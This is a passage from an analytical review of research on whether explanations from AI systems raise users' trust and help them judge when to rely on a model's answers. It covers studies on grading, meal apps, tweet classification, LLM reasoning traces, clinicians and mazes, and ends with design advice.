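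Much of this variation probably arises because the studies differ in what they call explainability and trust. Some used SHAP or LIME on opaque models, and others used readable models. Seventeen of the 90 were mainly about data governance and ethics. Sixty measured trust with questionnaires, and the other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews. Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies that did not report statistics, but they do not explain how they got correlations from interviews. They also report a second, slightly different result for the same analysis (0.194, with an interval from 0.174 to 0.210). They call the correlation "moderate" in one place and "weak" in another, though it is weak by the scale they cite.

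A correlation also cannot show that explanations cause trust. In a survey, people may rate a system as more explainable because they already trust it. Experiments that assign explanations at random avoid this problem and also show when the effect appears.

### People who got a worse result than they expected

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 people on an online course who had graded one another's essays. An algorithm then adjusted the grades, because some graders were harsher or less accurate than others. Each learner got their grade with one of three messages, then answered questions about the grading that produced a trust score from 0 to 6:

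| Message | Trust if the grade was lower than expected | Trust if it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade, in one sentence | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the algorithm adjusts for graders' bias and accuracy | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| All of this, plus the original grades and how they changed | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The messages made no significant difference to trust overall, but their effect depended on whether learners were disappointed. Disappointed learners trusted the system more when they read how it corrected for unfair graders, but lost that trust when they also saw the original grades. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures confused them or drew their attention back to the disappointing result.

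Only 30 to 39 people saw each message, and Kizilcec then split these groups into disappointed learners and others. One of the four questions in the trust score asked how well people understood the grading, which is not the same as trusting it. Kizilcec reports no effect on learners who got the grade they expected, but their average trust score was lower with the second message than with the first. The second message therefore closed the gap between the two groups partly by lowering the trust scores of satisfied learners.

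If the pattern holds for loans, a short explanation of how the bank makes decisions might raise Ana's trust, since the bank refused her, but have little effect on the trust of an applicant it accepted. A printout of every calculation might leave Ana as suspicious as before.

### Explanations with nothing in them

People sometimes respond to being given a reason, whatever the reason is. In a 1978 experiment, Langer and colleagues asked people at a library copying machine to let a researcher go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was only "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed.

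Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether empty explanations affect trust in a phone app that recommends meals. Thirty people used the app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read that the app used the mother's details to work out her calorie and nutrient needs, and saw the app's level of certainty for each recommendation.

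| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed strongly | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Empty explanations did nearly as well as real ones, although real ones produced more strong agreement. Each group had ten people, and Eiband and colleagues did not test for statistical significance. The empty explanations contained one real claim, that following the recommendation would give the user the best result, and this may have led some people to choose the salad. Eiband and colleagues recommend that future studies include a group with empty explanations, because if researchers compare real explanations only with no explanation, they cannot separate the effect of the content from the effect of getting any reason.

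Explanations can also lower trust, for instance when they look wrong. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI worked. People given these explanations were less likely to follow the AI than people given none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, an experiment on image classification, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Users can disagree with an explanation that highlights a patch of background in a photograph, but an empty sentence about "the algorithm" gives them nothing to disagree with.

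### When people can see how accurate the model is

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied accuracy and explanations together. Their participants decided whether tweets were offensive, first alone and then with a classifier's answers in front of them. One classifier was right 97% of the time and another 76%. A third had learned from reversed labels and was right only 3% of the time. Some participants saw the four words that mattered most to the classifier highlighted in each tweet, some saw four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlights. The 286 people in the analysis then filled in a trust questionnaire, with these averages on a scale from 1 to 5:

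| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Random explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. People trusted every version of the best classifier more than every version of the middle one, and they trusted the worst classifier least, whatever explanations came with it. Explanations never raised trust. Even faithful ones lowered it for the best classifier, perhaps because the highlighted words were not the ones people would have chosen. Faithful explanations also didn't make people feel they understood the best classifier better. Their average rating of understanding was 4.1 without explanations and 3.9 with faithful ones.

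When the best classifier was wrong, people who saw faithful explanations changed a correct answer to match it in 36% of the possible cases, compared with 6% for people who saw no explanations. By this measure, the explanations increased reliance on the classifier even though they lowered the ratings. But each person had only about one chance to make this change, and Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous.

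Participants could see for themselves whether a tweet was offensive, so they could judge the classifier without an explanation. In the speed-dating experiments by Ahn and colleagues, people could not tell whether a prediction was right unless they learned the outcome. Learning the outcome raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations raised it by 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations in four comparisons. Only one of these increases was statistically significant, and that result depended on which cases the researchers excluded.

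Ahn and colleagues conclude that interpretability led to no robust improvement in trust, but all four estimates of its effect were positive, so the results are compatible with a small effect. The average effect of feedback is also hard to interpret, because going beyond the model's estimate increases the weight of advice but doesn't clearly show trust in that estimate. With feedback, the share of predictions in which people went beyond the model's estimate rose from 8% to 21%, and the share in which they moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%.

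The model in these experiments did better than people. Feedback on a bad model would probably lower trust, much as participants in Papenmeier and colleagues' study distrusted the classifier they could see was wrong.

### The kind of explanation

Studies that compare several explanations of the same model can show whether the kind of explanation matters. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. One group saw no explanations, and another saw how important each feature was. A third saw counterfactuals with a single value, such as the floor area at which the AI would have predicted a higher price. The fourth saw counterfactuals with a range of values. In the final round, people chose whether to estimate each price themselves or let the AI do it.

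Only the group that saw ranges chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations. But the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the evidence that ranges work better than single values is weaker than Röber and colleagues suggest. When the researchers hid three of the ten features of each house, the advantage of ranges disappeared, and every group relied on the AI most of the time. People who lack the information to decide for themselves may rely on a model with or without an explanation.

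People who saw ranges relied on the AI more, but they were not significantly better at predicting its prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found the reverse with a visible two-feature model, which people could predict better but did not follow more closely.

Other recent experiments found higher trust ratings. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), programmers saw an AI's recommendation to accept or reject a piece of code. They trusted the system significantly more when they also saw reasons and explanations next to the relevant lines. The type of explanation had a significant effect, accounting for about 20% of the variation in ratings that remained after allowing for differences between people. The meta-analysis found only 4%, although the two figures are not directly comparable. One likely reason for the larger effect is that programmers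 could check each comment against the code beside it.

*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that people trusted a system more when it came with explanations, whether these were rules, pictures or text. With rules, the average total score on the trust questionnaire rose from 56.4 to 59.9, where possible scores run from 19 to 95. But the total includes ratings of familiarity, which can rise just because people have used a system for longer.

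### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain any answer at length, and length alone can raise people's confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely it was that a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were correct. In the main experiment on wording, 179 people saw answers in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated certainty (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, and short ones 24 to 34.

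People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. The data favoured a difference over no difference by 25 to 1 for long versus short explanations, and by more than 100 to 1 for short explanations versus none. The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People were much less confident when the model wrote that it was not sure.

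These were older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o), and most participants knew little about the subjects of the exam questions, so they had little to judge a model by except how sure it sounded. People may react differently to moral questions, on which most already have an opinion. In an experiment with 800 people, Park, Deng and colleagues (*Critical or Compliant?*, 2025) inserted errors into models' written reasoning about moral situations. People tended to trust the reasoning if they agreed with its conclusion, even when it contained errors. A confident tone made them less likely to examine the reasoning but hardly changed the trust they reported.

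Language models can also explain other models' explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts that explained predictions in seven settings, including credit risk and product defects. Everyone saw each chart twice, once by itself and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol explaining how to read it. With the text, average trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale. People's ratings of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96.

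The rise in felt understanding statistically accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point rise in trust. This fits the idea that people trust what they understand, but Truss and colleagues only asked people whether they understood the model and did not test them. They acknowledge that this analysis cannot show that understanding caused the trust. Each rating also came from a single question, and a clear, friendly text could raise both.

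The study compared a chart with text to the same chart without it, so the result does not show how much people would have trusted the system with no explanation at all. The text also did more than explain, because the researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to end with how the chart helps real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. People who saw one of the texts read that such heat maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. They might reasonably trust a system more after reading that, even if they still could not understand the chart.

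The rise was larger for people who rarely used explanation tools. It was smallest, and not statistically significant, in the setting that used highlighted words in a short biography, where people already rated their understanding highest.

### Doctors and other clinicians

Clinicians have more at stake than people in most online experiments. Rosenbacke (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and found only ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust:

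| Finding | Studies | Clinicians in each study |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rose | 5 | 295, 86, 31, 10 and one unreported number |
| No significant effect | 3 | 223, 13 and 2 |
| Trust rose or fell, depending on the explanation | 2 | 41 and 24 |

More studies favour explanations than not, but the five positive ones are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The largest was a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, who were more inclined to trust and use AI if they found its results more explainable. As with the meta-analysis, this is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction. In another study, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed, but people are not always good judges of what changed their minds, and the question was leading. A third study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust.

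In the largest study that found no effect, 223 physicians saw X-rays with and without annotations. The annotations had little or no effect on how much the physicians trusted the AI. They helped physicians without specialist training in radiology make more accurate diagnoses, but they did not help radiologists. Explanations can therefore be useful to clinicians without raising their trust. Rosenbacke rates the risk of bias in all ten studies as moderate or higher.

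The two mixed studies suggest why explanations sometimes fail in practice. Some physicians and pharmacists skipped them because they were long or repetitive, or because they slowed down the decision. Others read them only to confirm what they already thought. Users learn nothing from an explanation they don't read, although the meal app suggests that its presence may still reassure them.

### How much the effect varies

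Dividing each change in trust by the spread of people's scores puts several of these results on a rough common scale:

| Study | Comparison | Change in trust, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Kizilcec, disappointed learners | Procedure explained, against the grade alone | +0.6 |
| Atf and Lewis, average | More explainable, against less | +0.4 |
| Truss and colleagues | Chart with text, against the chart alone | +0.3 |
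| Ahn and colleagues | Explanation, against none | +0.1 |
| Kizilcec, disappointed learners | Procedure and original grades, against the grade alone | −0.2 |
| Papenmeier and colleagues, 97% accurate | Faithful highlights, against none | −0.7 |
| Papenmeier and colleagues, 76% accurate | Random highlights, against none | −0.8 |

Single experiments give imprecise estimates, especially when the groups are small, but their results differ by far more than the average effect. They support a small average rise in trust, but the result in any one case depends on what the explanation contains, how accurate the model appears and who reads it. A hospital that wants its doctors to trust an accurate model might do better to show them how the model's past predictions turned out. If it also adds explanations, it would need to test them with its own doctors to find out whether trust rises or falls.

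## Whether the added trust is deserved

An explanation that raises trust can do harm if it leads people to accept wrong answers they would otherwise have caught. An explanation that helps people judge a model's answers should widen the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

### A model no better than its users

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when given a model's predictions and explanations of them than they did alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked at eight such results in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that the model alone would have done better in every case. In one experiment, people working alone correctly sorted 51.1% of hotel reviews into genuine and deceptive, people with the model and its explanations sorted 74.6%, and the model alone sorted 87.0%. When a model is that much better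 than its users, anything that makes them copy its answers, even an uninformative explanation, will improve their decisions.

Bansal and colleagues therefore tested a model that was about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 people online. Some classified 50 reviews, of either beers or books, as positive or negative, and others answered 20 logic questions of the kind US law schools use for admission. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, close to what people working alone had scored in pilot tests. People who judged reviews earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which nobody could do just by following the model.

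One group for each task worked alone. All the others saw the model's answer and its confidence, and most of them also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- The first gave reasons for the model's answer, either by highlighting words in the review or, for the logic questions, in a sentence or two.
- The second also gave reasons for the next most likely answer.
- The third, called adaptive, gave reasons for the second answer only when the model's confidence was low.

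On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the model's answer and confidence, they reached 89%, better than either they or the model did alone. When the first kind of explanation was added, they reached 88%. In none of the three tasks did any explanation make people significantly more accurate than showing the confidence alone. For each set of reviews, another group saw adaptive explanations in which a researcher, rather than software, chose the phrases to highlight. These people were not significantly more accurate, though they liked the explanations better. On beer reviews, 70% of them found the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

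These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, it made them about 5% more accurate even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the model's mistakes on book reviews and, because they found out after each review whether they had been right, learned to rely on it less. The significance tests they report compare overall accuracy, so the evidence for these opposite effects is weaker than the evidence that explanations brought no overall gain.

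The researchers also analysed a sample of people's comments on how they had used the model. Of the 138 people who mentioned using the explanations, only 17 mentioned using them to check the model's reasoning.

### The average over 33 studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between set answers. The effects are in standard deviations, with a small correction for small samples (Hedges' g). The table's last column converts each effect into the chance that a random person with an explained model does better than a random person in the comparison group, assuming normally distributed scores.

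| Comparison | Effect (95% interval) | Chance of doing better |
|---|---|---|
| Explained model, against no help | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 64% |
| Explained model, against the model without explanations | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 53% |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 51% |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) | 58% |

The 0.52 includes the benefit of the model's answers, so only the other rows measure what explanations add. In Bansal and colleagues' test on beer reviews, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points among people who saw the model's confidence. An effect of 0.09 would therefore raise accuracy there by less than half a point, or one more correctly judged review for every four or five people who each judged 50.

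Even that estimate may be too high, because the studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits. A study has a higher risk of bias if, for example, the researchers excluded some people after assigning them to groups, or did not say how they assigned them. Without the four studies at high risk of bias, the average effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The effect did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

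Haag measured only the share of correct decisions. An average effect near zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that the explanations led them to accept more of the model's right answers and more of its wrong ones, as happened with the beer reviews.

### Exam problems with explanations by a language model

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report separately how many right and wrong answers people accepted from a language model. They gave 125 high school graduates eight problems each from an Indian entrance exam for engineering students, along with answers by DeepSeek R1, an older reasoning model. Four of the eight answers were wrong. The problems were meant to be too hard for the participants to solve, though not too hard for them to follow an explanation. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly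 judged whether an answer was right. There were five groups of 25:

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| A justification, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
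| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

According to the abstract, reasoning traces and justifications "increase user acceptance of LLM predictions regardless of their correctness". The table supports this for justifications but not for traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The abstract also says that only arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was just as wide with traces. With summaries, too, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with no explanation.

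The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and these results don't fit its claims either. The share was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% with the various explanations.

Palod and colleagues describe some differences as significant but report no significance tests. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements. If the judgements were independent, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 14 points for wrong answers. Compared with no explanation, arguments for and against did 7 points better and justifications did 4 points worse, both well within that margin. People shown traces accepted more right answers, and that increase is slightly larger than its margin of error. But each person made several of the judgements, so the true margins are probably wider.

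People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how useful they were. In 83% of cases, people said a justification had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, although a different model had written the justification afterwards. They said the same of 56.5% of the traces, which the model had produced on the way to its answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Most of the answers in this second group were wrong, which partly explains why people judged them better, and a trace that makes no sense to the reader may therefore be a useful warning.

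### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely improve decisions because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets someone verify the answer. Suppose a model says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person can either believe the model or solve the maze. If the model draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall.

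Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which does not establish whether the answer is right. If a model calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the highlighting may accurately show what the model relied on, but the review could still end by calling the film terrible. The reader would have to read the whole review to find out, which is the work the model was supposed to save. A bad reason does not prove the answer wrong either, because a model can be right for the wrong reason, so a reader who notices one still has to work out the answer.

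On this view, verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. A path that leads out of a maze proves there is a way out, even if the model found the answer another way. Faithfulness matters more to developers and auditors, who want to know how the model will behave on other cases.

Even a bad model is useful if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who is right 80% of the time alone and can always tell whether the model is right. With a model that is right only 10% of the time, this person would be right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

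As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanations let people verify the model's answer, and people working with the model clearly did better than either people or the model alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such advantage. The remaining three did, but the advantage also appeared when people saw only the model's answer and confidence. The match is close, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The experiments also differed in many other ways.

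### Testing the argument with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) provide a better test in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, because they varied how much effort checking took within one task. (Their study is one of the five successes on Fok and Weld's list, so it is not independent confirmation.) They propose that people weigh the effort of checking a model against what they stand to gain. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the answer.

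Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated model suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the first study, with 340 people, the mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where following a line is much easier than searching. It made no difference in the smallest, where people could easily find the exit themselves. The researchers had also expected a reduction in the middle size, but found none. In later studies, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, such as a highlighted path instead of written directions like "left, up, right, up". It also fell when people earned more for correct answers.

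These results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, and they support the view that the effort of checking matters. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because every wrong answer came with a path that crossed a wall, which anyone could recognise as a mistake. An explanation of a loan decision has no equally obvious sign of error.

A loan officer may have no way to verify a model's prediction when deciding on a loan. Fok and Weld point out that two applicants with identical records could get the same prediction, and one might repay while the other defaults. By the usual definition, an officer who followed the model both times relied on it appropriately once and over-relied once, although the officer couldn't tell the cases apart. They prefer to call reliance appropriate when the model is expected to do better than the person, given what the person can know, so an officer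 can appropriately follow a prediction that turns out to be wrong.

### Sources and contradictions

Answers to many factual questions are easier to check than a loan decision. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied people who used a language model's answers to such questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. The verification argument predicts this, since people can use a source to check an answer independently of the model.

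Over-reliance also fell when an explanation contained inconsistencies, such as two statements that cannot both be true. A reader who notices a contradiction knows something is wrong without looking anything up. However, a wrong answer can come with a consistent explanation, so the absence of contradictions is little reassurance.

### Making people think first

People do not always check a model's suggestions, even when they can. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated model listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested a replacement, with reasons. In a quarter of cases, it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing the wrong one. People could have noticed the omission by comparing the list with the photograph, but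 with ordinary explanations they followed 64% of these wrong suggestions.

The researchers tried three ways to make people think before accepting a suggestion. Some people had to make their own choice first, some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The three worked about equally well, and the table combines them:

| | No model | Ordinary explanations | Made to think first |
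|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the model when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the model was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making people think first reduced over-reliance, but when the model was wrong they still did much worse than people who had no model. Their overall accuracy barely changed. Since the method improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, it must have lowered it when the model was right, by roughly five percentage points. The method is therefore most useful where following a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

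This experiment also shows that trust ratings can be misleading. People who trusted the model more tended to follow more of its wrong suggestions, but not significantly more of its right ones. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A company that chose between designs by asking users which they trusted or preferred could easily pick the one that reduces over-reliance least.

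### Design choices

When an answer can be checked, designers should show the evidence for it instead of an account of the model's reasoning. A hospital's system could link a claim about a patient's allergy to the line it came from in the patient's record. Checking the link has to be quicker than finding the answer from scratch, so links will help most in long records, where a search would take a doctor several minutes.

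A loan officer can check whether Ana really missed a payment, but not whether she will repay the loan. An explanation that names the missed payment and links to the bank's record would let the officer catch a wrong input, but not a flaw in the model itself. To decide how far to rely on the model, the officer needs to know how often it is right about applicants like Ana, and whether officers do any better on their own.

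Designers should also try simple confidence scores before they add explanations. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the scores improved accuracy as much as any explanation did, and they take less time to read. They help only if the model is usually right when its confidence is high, so the developer has to test that first.

If accepting a wrong answer could cause serious harm, such as a missed tumour, the hospital can ask doctors to record their own opinion before they see the model's output. It should expect some doctors to dislike this, and it should measure the effect on patients the model diagnoses correctly as well as on those it misdiagnoses.

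Asking a language model for arguments on both sides takes little effort and may help, but the evidence comes from 25 people who saw such arguments. The evidence against showing only a justification for the answer is stronger, because Kim and colleagues also found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers. A bank that wants to use either approach could first test it on old applications where it knows the model made a mistake, and count how many of those mistakes its loan officers catch.
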